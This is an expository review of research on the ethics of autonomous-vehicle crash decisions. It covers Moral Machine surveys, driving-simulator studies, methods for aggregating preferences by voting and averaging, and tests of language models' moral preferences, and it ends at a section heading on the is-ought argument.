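The Moral Machine does not let participants choose to treat two groups equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this matters with 2,352 people, in samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and the United Kingdom. They asked about one feature at a time, such as whether AVs should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. About half the participants had to choose one group over the other, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's global results. This is good evidence that the main preferences found by the Moral Machine did not result from self-selection among its participants, at least in these two countries.

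The other participants could also choose to "treat the lives" of both groups equally, and most did. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. About 80% chose it when the groups were children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

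Awad and colleagues reply that the wording made equality look too attractive, because the other two options mentioned killing and the equality option did not. They suggest that an equally accurate version would say that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, so the wording mattered. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The main exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

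The reply also reports unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 visitors who moved at least one slider, the most common position for gender and fitness was equality, but most visitors still favoured the young. Social status was the only factor on which slider settings clearly differed from earlier choices. Visitors had tended to spare people of higher status but said they wanted to treat everyone equally. Each slider started near the website's estimate of that visitor's own preference, which may have encouraged people to stay close to their earlier answers. The reply finds the same pattern when it counts only the sliders that visitors moved, but the starting positions could still have influenced where they moved them.

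Some of the disagreement about age could come from averaging. An effect of 0.49 could appear even if only 49% of visitors always spared the young and everyone else ignored age. But if 80% ignored age, as Bigman and Gray's first study suggests, the effect could be no larger than 0.20. Either the two studies had very different participants, or many people answer differently when they see particular victims than when they choose a general policy. The close match between the forced choices makes the second explanation more likely.

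Bigman and Gray's question seems closer to the designer's problem, because a company sets a policy for a whole fleet. But equal treatment is an incomplete instruction, because a car that ignores age must still hit someone. The designer must also specify whether it should brake in its lane, minimise the number of people at risk or choose at random.

Surveys can leave out other answers too. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) ran two experiments, with 254 and 269 people, and found that participants preferred to leave decisions in such dilemmas to human drivers rather than AI. A survey can't record this preference if its only question is whom the car should hit.

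### Driving in virtual reality

Simulated driving is closer to real driving than clicking on a picture is. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put people in a virtual car travelling at 36 km/h through fog. Figures appeared ahead in both lanes, and the driver had four seconds to choose a lane with the arrow keys and could not brake. The analysis covers 189 people, with an average age of 24.

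Almost everyone spared the larger group. When one person stood in one lane and two in the other, only 7 of the 189 drivers hit the two. Drivers also tended to spare younger figures. To check whether height explained this, the researchers included a kneeling adult, and drivers still favoured the child. Being on the pavement gave a single person little protection, as most drivers mounted it and hit them to save a larger group on the road.

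In another test, the driver could avoid a group only by going over a cliff. About half did so even for the smallest groups, and the researchers estimated from their model that drivers generally switch to self-sacrifice when the group has five people. The virtual cliff posed no real danger, which may explain why participants seemed much more willing to sacrifice themselves than the buying intentions found by Bonnefon and colleagues would suggest. Some participants said they had driven into the group to stop the car before the cliff, expecting to injure people but not kill them because the car was moving slowly. Their choice may have been a reasonable judgement about risk, although the researchers recorded it as a refusal to sacrifice themselves.

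*How does the method change what we measure?* compares virtual reality with written dilemmas in two studies and finds only minor shifts in people's choices, so realism may matter less than its supporters hope. Written surveys therefore look like a more trustworthy substitute for virtual driving, although both could still differ from what people do on a real road.

### Whether haste changes the answer

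Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017), in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, gave 105 drivers either one second or four seconds to choose which of two obstacles to hit. The obstacles could be objects, animals or people. In some trials one lane was empty, so hitting the obstacle in the other lane was almost certainly a mistake. Drivers made this mistake in 12.0% of those trials when they had one second and in 2.8% when they had four.

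The researchers also fitted a model that gave each obstacle a single value and predicted that drivers would usually spare the more valuable one. It predicted 91.6% of choices when drivers had four seconds and 80.8% when they had one. If drivers made mistakes as often in the other trials as they did when one lane was empty, mistakes alone would lower the accuracy to about 83.5%, which accounts for three quarters of the drop. Most of the effect of time pressure in this experiment therefore looks like error rather than a change in moral priorities.

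Two smaller simulator studies used a steering wheel. In one, *Is Driving Simulation a Viable Method for Examining Drivers' Ethical Choices?* by Pradhan, Jeong and Ross, a truck suddenly pulled out from behind an oncoming school bus, and the participant's own brakes failed. Afterwards, 11 of the 16 participants said the most ethical response was one that would have avoided the bus, but only 7 had avoided it. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers also could not tell whether participants had noticed the bus, so those who hit it may not have chosen to.

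Wang, Miller and Zhang (2025), in *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, used a similar crash with 31 students, who saw the two vehicles four, five or seven seconds ahead. The students minimised harm in 44%, 74% and 61% of their choices respectively, so more time did not steadily improve the choices. All the students met the scenarios in the same order, so practice may have affected the results. Direction mattered at least as much as time. Students made the less harmful choice in about 80% of cases when steering right would avoid the bus, but in only 40% when they had to steer left. Swerving right may be a habit in a country where people drive on the right. Researchers who tested only one layout could easily have mistaken that habit for a moral preference.

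In *Null hypothesis significance testing vs. Bayesian inference using generalized linear mixed models*, Dalla Bona, Spoto and colleagues (2026) gave 185 people three written dilemmas in which an AV could sacrifice them, as its passenger, to save three pedestrians. One group had to answer within seven seconds, another had to wait at least a minute, and a third had no time restrictions. On average, 65% of the hurried group chose to sacrifice themselves, compared with 55% of the group that had to wait and 59% of the third group. These differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers had planned for only a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect of haste. Differences between individuals accounted for much more of the variation in answers than the time limit did, so results may depend more on who takes part than on how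 quickly they answer.

### Sharing risk instead of choosing victims

All these experiments present a crash that is about to happen. Krügel and Uhl asked about ordinary driving instead. Their participants saw an AV between two other road users and could drag it to any of 99 positions across the lane. Moving the AV closer to one road user raised the probability of hitting them. The overall probability of a crash was very small and lowest in the middle. The participants had to assume that any collision would kill everyone involved.

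On average, participants moved the car modestly towards the vehicle with fewer occupants, whereas they would have left it in the middle if they only wanted to avoid crashes. The researchers estimated that changing from equal numbers on both sides to five people on one side and one on the other shifted the car's position by about 9 of the 99 steps when the car was empty, and by about 8 when participants imagined themselves inside. Participants also gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant. The cyclist's greater vulnerability cannot easily explain this, because every collision in the task was equally deadly.

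The results for passengers are surprising, because moving away from the middle raised their own risk too. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may be weaker when people face a small risk instead of certain death. That is plausible, since many people who would not die for strangers might accept a tiny extra risk for them. But the surveys that revealed the dilemma asked which car people would buy, whereas this study asked where the car should drive. To show that the lower risk explains the difference, researchers would need to ask the same question about a small risk and about certain death.

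The sample was also less representative than it appears. Of 4,104 Germans who started the survey, only the 1,807 who answered two comprehension questions correctly could finish it. This probably improved the quality of the answers, but it excluded more than half of those who started, and a fleet would affect the risks these people face too. How long participants took had no detectable effect on where they put the car, although they were under no time pressure.

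Other research on ordinary traffic suggests that people judge more than outcomes. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) presented everyday traffic scenes to professional ethicists and members of the public, in writing or as video simulations. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver followed the rules and whether there was a collision. Character had the most consistent effect on people's judgements. For instance, people think better of someone rushing an injured passenger to hospital than of a drunk driver. Character is hard to turn into a weight for a planner, because an AV has no motives of that kind.

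### Predicting choices from six attributes

Researchers use choice experiments to try to obtain the numbers a planner needs. For *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and analysed the answers of 87. Each person completed 24 choice tasks. Each task described two possible actions by an AV, and the person could choose either or neither. The descriptions covered six attributes: physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of a full life the victim had already had, whether the AV broke the law, and environmental harm.

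The researchers then fitted a preference model, which gives each level of each attribute a weight and adds up the weights to score an action. If U is the score and the choice is between actions A and B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

If two actions have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. In dangerous scenarios, the first version of the model gave a severe injury a weight of 0.455 and a death a weight of −0.697, a gap of 1.152. If two actions differed only in this respect, the model would predict that 24% of people choose the one in which the victim dies.

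That seems high, since every participant said an AV should always take physical harm into account. One likely reason is that the experiment could not separate the attributes well. It had only 12 dangerous scenarios, and the first model used 23 weights and constants to describe the answers. Many of the estimates were strongly correlated, so the researchers removed or merged some before testing how well the model predicted choices. The model's overall predictions are therefore more trustworthy than any single weight.

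The simplified model correctly predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. To test it, the researchers divided the data into five parts and predicted each part with a model fitted to the other four. Accuracy ranged from 57.5% to 66.6%. This shows that the six attributes capture some of the pattern in people's choices.

The figure also could not have come close to 100%, because participants disagreed with each other. A model that makes the same prediction for everyone must be wrong about whoever is in the minority. The researchers measured agreement at 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If the two actions were about equally popular overall, then at most 77% of people chose the more popular action in an average scenario. So the model achieved at least half of the possible improvement over guessing.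 But recording the most popular answer to each scenario might have been more accurate than adding up weights.

How well the model would perform on new cases is less clear. The experiment had only 30 scenarios, and each participant answered 24 of them. Unless the researchers kept whole scenarios out of the fitting, the model had already been fitted to other people's answers to the scenarios it was tested on. This matters because an AV would constantly encounter combinations of circumstances that nobody had judged.

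The 63.8% figure also does not test the most important part of the proposed system. Gros and colleagues want an AV to first choose any action that avoids serious physical harm, and to use the weights only when both actions are equally serious or equally mild. No task offered a choice between serious and mild harm, because an earlier pilot had suggested that people would almost always choose the mild one. That assumption is reasonable, but the figure covers only the closer choices, where both harms were serious or both were mild.

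This also makes it misleading to compare the result with the 91.6% of choices predicted in Sütfeld and colleagues' driving experiment. Many of those choices were easy, such as whether to hit a person or an object. A simpler model that put the obstacles into five categories and treated all single humans as equal predicted almost as many, 91.2%. A model's score can therefore depend on how easy the questions were and how much people disagree.

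Some of the Dutch participants doubted their own answers. Several said they might choose differently if they saw the same scenario again, and others were unsure whether a person who caused the danger should suffer a worse injury. The model treats these hesitant choices as the same kind of data as confident ones.

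## Learning one preference model from many people

Gros and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all their participants' answers, which hides the disagreement between them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) instead uses the Moral Machine's data to fit a separate preference model to each person, then combines the models' choices by voting. The paper proposes that an AV should approximate what society would choose, because philosophers have not agreed on principles that a programmer could write down. The system would decide only when the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

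### The four steps

The system describes every possible outcome with a list of numbers, called features. In the Moral Machine data there are 23: how many of each of 20 types of character would die, how many would die in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Each voter compares pairs of outcomes and chooses the one they prefer.
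2. A computer fits a list of weights, or weight vector, to each voter's choices, with one weight per feature.
3. It averages the weight vectors of all the voters.
4. In an emergency, the car multiplies each option's features by the average weights, adds up the results and takes the option with the highest score.

The second step uses a random-utility model, which assumes that how much a voter likes an option varies a little from moment to moment. If x is the list of features and β the voter's weight vector, the voter's liking for the option follows a bell curve centred on the score β·x. The voter chooses whichever option they like more at that moment. With a variance of ½ for each option, the probability of choosing x over another option z is

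P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

where Φ converts a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 84% and a gap of 2 gives 98%. The computer looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers as likely as possible. This search has no false peaks where it could get stuck, so a computer can repeat it for more than a million voters.

### An example with three options

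Suppose the average weights, using invented numbers, are −1.0 for each person harmed, a further −0.4 if that person is crossing legally and a further −0.2 if they are a passenger. The car can hit two people crossing illegally (−2.0), hit one person crossing legally (−1.4), or hit a wall and kill its only passenger (−1.2). It hits the wall because that option has the highest score.

The gap between the two best options is only 0.2, and Φ(0.2) is 58%. Every car in the fleet would therefore always sacrifice its passenger in this situation, even though the model predicts that 42% of choices would favor the second option.

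In this example, the car gets the same result as an election would, without holding one. The table shows how the options would do under three common voting rules if voters' rankings followed the model. Plurality counts first choices. Borda gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Copeland counts how many other options each option beats in head-to-head votes.

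| Option | Score | First choices | Average Borda points | Head-to-head wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger dies | −1.2 | 52% | 1.37 | 2 |
| One person crossing legally dies | −1.4 | 37% | 1.15 | 1 |
| Two people crossing illegally die | −2.0 | 11% | 0.49 | 0 |

Noothigattu and colleagues explain this agreement with a proof. Swapping the two options in any ranking that puts the passenger option above the legal-crossing option can't produce a more common ranking, because the passenger option has the higher score. A voting rule that treats all voters and options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, therefore can't select the lower-scoring option unless it also selects the higher-scoring one. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so they select the top-scoring option, either alone or in a tie for first place.

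They also prove that when their system uses Borda or Copeland, removing losing options does not change the winner. This matters for a planner that generates hundreds of trajectories and discards most of them. An ordinary Borda election lacks this guarantee. Suppose half the voters rank five manoeuvres in the order x, u, v, y, w and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. Then x wins, but if the planner discards the losing options u and v, y wins. A car using ordinary Borda could therefore hit a different person because its planner had discarded trajectories it would not have chosen anyway.

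Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, extend the result to more voting rules and other random-utility models. They think this helps a designer justify a car's decision, because the designer can cite the good properties of every rule that would have made the same choice.

That justification is weaker than it looks, because the rules agree only when applied to the model. A model that gives every option a single score always ranks the options consistently, but the majority preferences of real voters can form a cycle. If a third of people rank three manoeuvres A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, so no option beats both of the others. Fioravanti and colleagues show that many well-known rules fail their test of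 efficiency when voters can hold any combination of rankings. Averaging the voters into one set of weights removes such cycles from the calculation without resolving the disagreement among the voters.

### Why the decision takes microseconds

Scoring one option takes 23 multiplications and 22 additions. A processor that does a billion such operations a second, one after another, can score ten options in less than half a microsecond. Scoring two options with all 1.3 million individual models would take the same processor about 0.12 seconds. In the earlier example of a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, that delay would raise the impact speed by about 6 km/h. Parallel hardware would be faster, but averaging the models in advance makes such hardware unnecessary.

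Because each score is a weighted sum, the average of a million voters' scores for an option equals the score computed from their average weights. Averaging the weights therefore also identifies the option with the highest average score. It can give a different result from using each voter's weights separately only if the aim is to reproduce a vote.

The arithmetic is therefore much easier than filling in the 23 features from what the car's sensors detect.

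### What 98.2% accuracy measures

Noothigattu and colleagues fitted their system to 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters. They then tested it on dilemmas with different numbers of options, using 3,000 dilemmas for each number. The system chose the same option as a simulated vote in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

The voters in this simulation were the fitted models, not people. For each vote, the researchers picked a model at random and drew a ranking from it. They then applied the Borda rule to all the rankings. The 98.2% therefore measures how often the averaged model agrees with a vote among the individual models. It does not measure how well either matches people's actual answers, or whether the chosen option is right.

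An average and a vote can disagree when some voters have much larger weights than others. Suppose two voters score option A higher by 1, while a third scores option B higher by 3. The average favours B by a third of a point. In a simulated vote, the first two would each choose A 84% of the time and the third almost never, so A would win with 56% of the votes. The high agreement suggests that such cases were rare among the fitted models, and so that the shortcut in the third step rarely changes the outcome.

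The second step is more doubtful. The average voter made about 14 comparisons, which is too few to determine 23 weights, so many different sets of weights would fit the same voter's choices equally well. Nobody knows the voters' true weights, so the researchers tested the method on 20 invented voters whose weights they had chosen. With ten features, the learned models picked the correct winner of a five-way vote 84.3% of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% after 100. With 20 features, the figures fell to 74.6% and 88.2%.

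Doubling the number of simulated voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy at 30 comparisons from 84.3% to 89.3%. The researchers expect much of the noise in individual models to cancel out over a million people. That is reasonable for random errors, such as a careless click, but averaging does not remove errors that most voters share. For example, Moral Machine visitors favoured people of higher status in their decisions but not in their slider settings. If the sliders reflect their considered view, an average of their decisions will be wrong about status no matter how many people take part.

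A smaller group can supply better data. Some of the same researchers used the method with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 comparisons. Models of their preferences predicted about 90% of their choices. This is encouraging for the method, but these people knew the charity's work well, whereas almost nobody has experience choosing whom a car should hit.

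Collecting more answers would not fix the problem with the features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that the Moral Machine includes contentious features such as gender and profession but leaves out the probability and degree of harm, both of which a planner needs. In the three-option example, suppose the car has only a 50% chance of hitting the two people crossing illegally. Multiplying −2.0 by 0.5 gives −1.0, so the car would now drive at them instead of the wall. But the voters compared only certain deaths, so their answers don't show that they would accept this multiplication.

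### Learning from a person's group

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) addresses the shortage of answers per person with a hierarchical model. The model assumes that each person's weights vary around the average of a group, such as a country, and it estimates the group's average and its members' weights together. When a person has given few answers on some point, the model relies on the group's average. As that person gives more answers, the model relies more on them.

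The model also learns which weights tend to go together. If people who strongly favour saving infants also tend to favour pregnant women, it can estimate someone's weight for pregnant women from their choices about infants. To reduce the number of weights, the model breaks the characters down into 18 more general features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A female doctor's value is then the sum of the values for being human, female and a doctor, so every dilemma involving a doctor provides some information about that value.

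Kim and colleagues took 13 decisions from each of 10,000 Moral Machine visitors. For samples of 4 to 128 people, they fitted their model to each person's first eight decisions and used it to predict the other five. Accuracy kept improving as the sample grew. A version that treated everyone separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to learn about another. The researchers' model also outperformed versions with a single set of weights for everybody, which suggests that individual differences are large enough to be worth modelling.

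They found further support in response times. Among 1,727 American visitors, answers were slower on average when the model's predicted probability of swerving was near 50%. The model had not used response times, so this is independent evidence that the choices it predicted to be close were also hard for people. A voting system could also use response times to distinguish a firm preference from near indifference, which a click alone does not reveal.

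### A neural network as a guide

Adding up weights also limits what a model can represent. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) describes dilemmas in which a pregnant woman crosses illegally in front of the car and a cat crosses legally in the other lane. About 78% of visitors saved the woman. A model that added up values for the characters, a penalty for crossing illegally and a penalty for swerving predicted only 41%, because the two penalties outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. A neural network, which can learn combinations of features, predicted 80%.

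To find out what the simple model was missing, the researchers looked for the dilemmas where it disagreed most with the network, worked out what those dilemmas had in common, and added that to the simple model as a new rule. The first rule was that a human should be saved before an animal, whatever the traffic light shows. Adding six such rules raised the simple model's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%, close to the network's 77.4%.

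*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), by the same three researchers, runs four rounds of this process on a slightly larger set of 15.2 million decisions. All the models in the table except the last were tested on decisions they had not been fitted to.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and crossing illegally only | 63.0% |
| Values for the characters only | 71.9% |
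| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| Values, penalties and rules from four rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most popular answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a rough ceiling for any model that makes the same prediction for everyone. It is slightly too high because the researchers calculated it from the same decisions it was predicting. The simple model with the extra rules achieved 88% of the possible improvement over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. So a short list of readable rules can predict these choices about as well as a network with more than 3,000 parameters, and would be much easier for a regulator to inspect.

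The rules also reveal preferences that a designer may not want to copy. To match the network, Agrawal and colleagues had to exclude criminals from the rule that humans come before animals. They confirmed the effect in a new experiment, where participants choosing between a person and a dog were 11 to 28 percentage points less likely to save the person if that person was a criminal. Another experiment largely confirmed that people are more lenient towards children crossing illegally when no adult is with them.

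The comparison with the network also uncovered strange data. In one dilemma, the car could stay in its lane and kill four people or swerve and kill a dog and three cats. More than 99% of the 649 answers were for killing the people, compared with 11% to 26% in 44 very similar dilemmas. Random variation among 649 independent people could not produce this result, although the researchers treat it as noise. A fault in the data or somebody clicking the same answer hundreds of times seems more likely. Either would be harmless in a psychology experiment that discards such cases, but more serious if the answers controlled cars.

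### Language models as a substitute for voters

Language models learn from human writing, so they might reproduce people's preferences without anyone collecting comparisons. They are too slow to decide during a crash, but a designer could use their answers to set weights in advance. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) tested four models on the dilemmas and found that they broadly shared people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but followed them more strictly.

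*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, by bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), extends the test to 52 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. People spare humans over pets about 80% of the time, which is a preference of about 0.6 on the Moral Machine's scale. GPT-4 scored above 0.9, which means it spared the humans more than 95% of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes larger models' preferences as exaggerated and almost deterministic.

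Exaggerating a preference can change the car's choice when preferences conflict, but not when only one is at stake, since a car that follows the majority will save the humans every time anyway. GPT-4o's preference for people who obey the law was about twice as strong as the human one (0.8 against 0.4), while its preference for the young was less than half as strong (0.2 against 0.5). It could therefore choose differently from most people between a child crossing illegally and an old man crossing legally, even though it favors both the young and the law-abiding, as most people do.

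Some models reversed human preferences. For example, Claude 3 Opus favoured people of lower status. Updates could also have large effects. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash spared passengers over pedestrians about 85% of the time, and a later version spared pedestrians about 85% of the time. People are almost indifferent between the two. A carmaker that took its weights from such a model could reverse its policy towards pedestrians by installing a routine update. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages. Most did not match human preferences closely, although they did about as well in rarely used languages as in common ones.

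Larger language models come closer to average human judgments in the Moral Machine. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* compares 75 model versions, nearly all released in 2024 and 2025. It treats the nine Moral Machine effects as coordinates and measures each model's distance from the human average. That distance falls by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times as large. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human average, but mainly among the smaller models.

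A model closer to the human average is not always better. That average includes a preference of 0.49 for sparing the young, so a model that ignored age and matched people on everything else would still be 0.49 away. When given the option, most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore age. By this measure, a model that ignored age would be less aligned with people than one that copied their forced choices.

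Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, question whether some of these models have stable preferences. They repeated Takemoto's test on a small model, Llama 2 7B, and got almost the same results. But when they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model either chose (B) or gave no valid answer in nearly every dilemma, and almost all its apparent moral preferences reversed.

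Oh and Demberg also found that Takemoto's dilemmas did not distribute the victims evenly between the two labels. If elderly victims appear more often under "Case 1", and a model tends to answer "Case 1" whatever the dilemma, its answers will seem to show a preference about age. With balanced dilemmas, some models chose at random on several factors. Small changes in wording still altered the preferences of every model they tested.

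This is a strong objection to the findings about small models. Its effect on the trend with size is less clear, since a bias towards one label would probably not bring larger models steadily closer to people. But the 2026 study gave every model the same form of question, so it can't show whether the larger models would answer a differently worded question the same way. A designer would need to know that before taking any weights from these models.

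Developers can also change these preferences deliberately. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on a small set of solved economic games, none of which involved cars. They trained one version to act in its own interest and the other to follow a rule that a person could want everyone to follow. Both versions gave answers favoring AVs that save more lives. When family members were in the car, the self-interested version's stated willingness to buy one fell, much as people's did in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys, but the other version's did not. The original GPT-4o consistently favored others over itself. A language model's answers therefore depend on its developer's choices as well as on the public's views.

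### What averaging does to a minority

A system based on real voters has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examine how often a minority gets its way when a system averages voters' weight vectors in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). They assume a population of two groups, in which everyone within a group has the same weights, and consider only the cases where the groups disagree.

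Only the direction of a weight vector affects which option scores highest, so the angle between two vectors measures how much they disagree. At 0° the groups have the same priorities, and at 180° they have opposite ones. A group that cares only about how many people die and a group that cares only about who is crossing legally are at 90°. If differences between options are equally likely to point in any direction, the proportion of cases that the groups dispute is the angle between them divided by 180°. The minority's share of those disputes is

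minority's share = (angle between average and majority) / (angle between minority and majority)

For a minority of 30%, this gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |

The minority gets almost its proportional share when the groups nearly agree and much less when they don't, because opposing weights cancel. When the two groups' weights point 150° apart, most of what the minority wants is the reverse of what the majority wants, so the minority's votes mainly shorten the average vector without turning it very far. The car would then do what the majority wants in about 90% of cases and what the minority wants in about 27%.

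Whether averaging is unfair to the minority depends on what it is compared with. If the groups voted separately on every dilemma, the majority would win every dispute, so averaging gives the minority more than majority rule would. Feffer and colleagues instead compare averaging with a proportional share. That standard is attractive for a fleet that makes the same kind of decision many times, because a group that loses one dispute can win another. It is less appealing if the minority prefers to protect one sex or social class, since few people would want the car to act on that view even 30% of the time.

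The result also depends on giving every vector the same length. Noothigattu and colleagues' method instead produces longer vectors for people whose answers are more consistent. If the 30% minority had vectors twice as long as the majority's, it would win 45% of disputes at 90°. So the actual system could also give a minority more than its share because its members answered more consistently.

### Exaggerating on purpose

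People may answer differently once they know that their answers will control cars. Feffer and colleagues model this as a game in which a majority group and a minority group can each report any weights they like. They prove that the majority can always choose a report that makes the average match its true priorities, whatever the minority reports.

Suppose the two groups' weights are 90° apart and the minority makes up 30% of people. The majority's true weights are 1 for the number of deaths and 0 for legality, while the minority's are 0 and 1. If both groups report honestly, the average weights are 0.7 for the number of deaths and 0.3 for legality. But suppose the majority reports 0.90 for the number of deaths and −0.43 for legality, as if it would rather hit people who are crossing legally. The average weight for legality becomes 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is almost zero. The share of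 disputes decided in the minority's favor falls from 26% to zero, and the minority can't improve its position by changing its own report.

This is an equilibrium, meaning neither group can do better by changing only its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins all the disputes in every such equilibrium. If the groups are similar in size and their priorities are nearly opposite, no equilibrium exists. With a 30% minority, this happens only when the angle between the groups' priorities is above about 155°.

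Real voters would find this harder because they answer comparisons instead of reporting weights, and they would need to know roughly how large each group is and where the average is. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that people who know these things would not need to coordinate. But a campaign group could easily tell its supporters how to answer, and a website that accepts anonymous answers could not stop one person from answering many times. The Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to lie because their answers controlled nothing, so their apparent honesty is weak evidence of how people would behave if a regulator adopted the system.

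### Other ways to combine preferences

Replacing the average of each weight with the median makes lying less useful, because one person's exaggeration can move an average a long way but can barely move a median. But if the voters form two groups that each agree internally, the median is always the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the voters' vectors, is not generally safe from strategic voting.

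Choosing one voter at random and using that person's weights solves both problems. Nobody gains by lying, since anyone's answers might become the rule, and a 30% minority has a 30% chance of supplying the voter. Economists call this random dictatorship, and many dislike it because it relies so heavily on chance and ignores everyone else's view. For cars, the designer would also have to decide how often to draw. A single draw for the whole fleet could impose an eccentric person's weights on every road user. A new draw for each crash would be proportional over time, but two identical crashes could end differently, and a victim's family might reasonably object that a lottery had picked the rule.

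Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters' preferences with several models instead of one. A car could store five weight vectors, for example, one for each group of voters, and still score every option within microseconds. This would preserve some of the disagreement that is lost in averaging. However, their proof that the common voting rules agree would no longer apply, so the designer would have to choose a voting rule and defend it. If that rule let the largest groups decide every dispute, the smaller groups would be no better off.

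Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile people with conflicting values, and suggest that voters discuss the issues as well as vote. Discussion could expose a misunderstanding, or a preference that someone can't defend to the people it would put at risk. It could also help settle which features the model should include before anyone compares outcomes. But discussion takes much more of each person's time than clicking through 13 pictures, so it would probably involve hundreds of people instead of a million. Someone would have to decide who takes part, and a group too small to include many cyclists or wheelchair users might give their safety less attention than a large survey would.

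## Whether predicting a choice shows that it is right

In principle, voters could answer honestly and carefully, a preference model could predict their answers almost perfectly, and a fair voting rule could combine them. A carmaker would then know what the public wants its cars to do in a crash, but not whether the cars should do it.

### Four claims about a preference model

A developer who says that a preference model works could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

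| Claim | What would support it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts people's choices | Correct predictions of answers it was not fitted to | It may only reproduce answers it has already seen |
| The model explains those choices | Signs that people respond to the features in the model | Simulator drivers may avoid a bus because they habitually swerve right, not because they value its passengers |
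| People would accept a car that used the model | Surveys about the car itself, sales or votes | People may approve of a car that sacrifices its passengers but refuse to buy one |
| The model's choices are right | A moral argument | Most people may share a prejudice |

A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. Recording the most popular answer to each Moral Machine dilemma predicted visitors' choices better than any fitted model, but a list of popular answers does not explain those choices. Visitors' choices favoured people of higher status, while their slider settings favoured equality, so the same visitors might reject a car that followed a perfect model of their choices. The voting system's 98.2% agreement with simulated votes does not directly support any of the four claims.

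A model could predict people's choices, explain them and win public acceptance, yet still be morally wrong. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) notes that most people in some parts of Europe hold prejudiced views about Roma people. Suppose a survey in one such town asks residents which of two pedestrians a car should hit. The pedestrians differ only in that one is recognisably Roma, and 80% of residents choose that person. A model that always predicts this choice is correct 80% of the time, the highest accuracy possible for a model that predicts the same choice for everyone. If it attributes the choice to ethnicity, its explanation is also correct, and the town might vote to install it. The car would still kill people because of their ethnicity, and the model's accuracy is no reason to think this is right.

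It is hard to believe that right and wrong are simply whatever a community decides. That view would make the model's choice right by definition, but it would also mean that a resident who objects to the prejudice is mistaken about morality until enough neighbours change their minds. Talat and colleagues mention slavery and homophobia as things that American society once accepted and now broadly rejects. If the view were correct, the early opponents of slavery would have been wrong about it until society came to agree with them.

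### The is-ought argument

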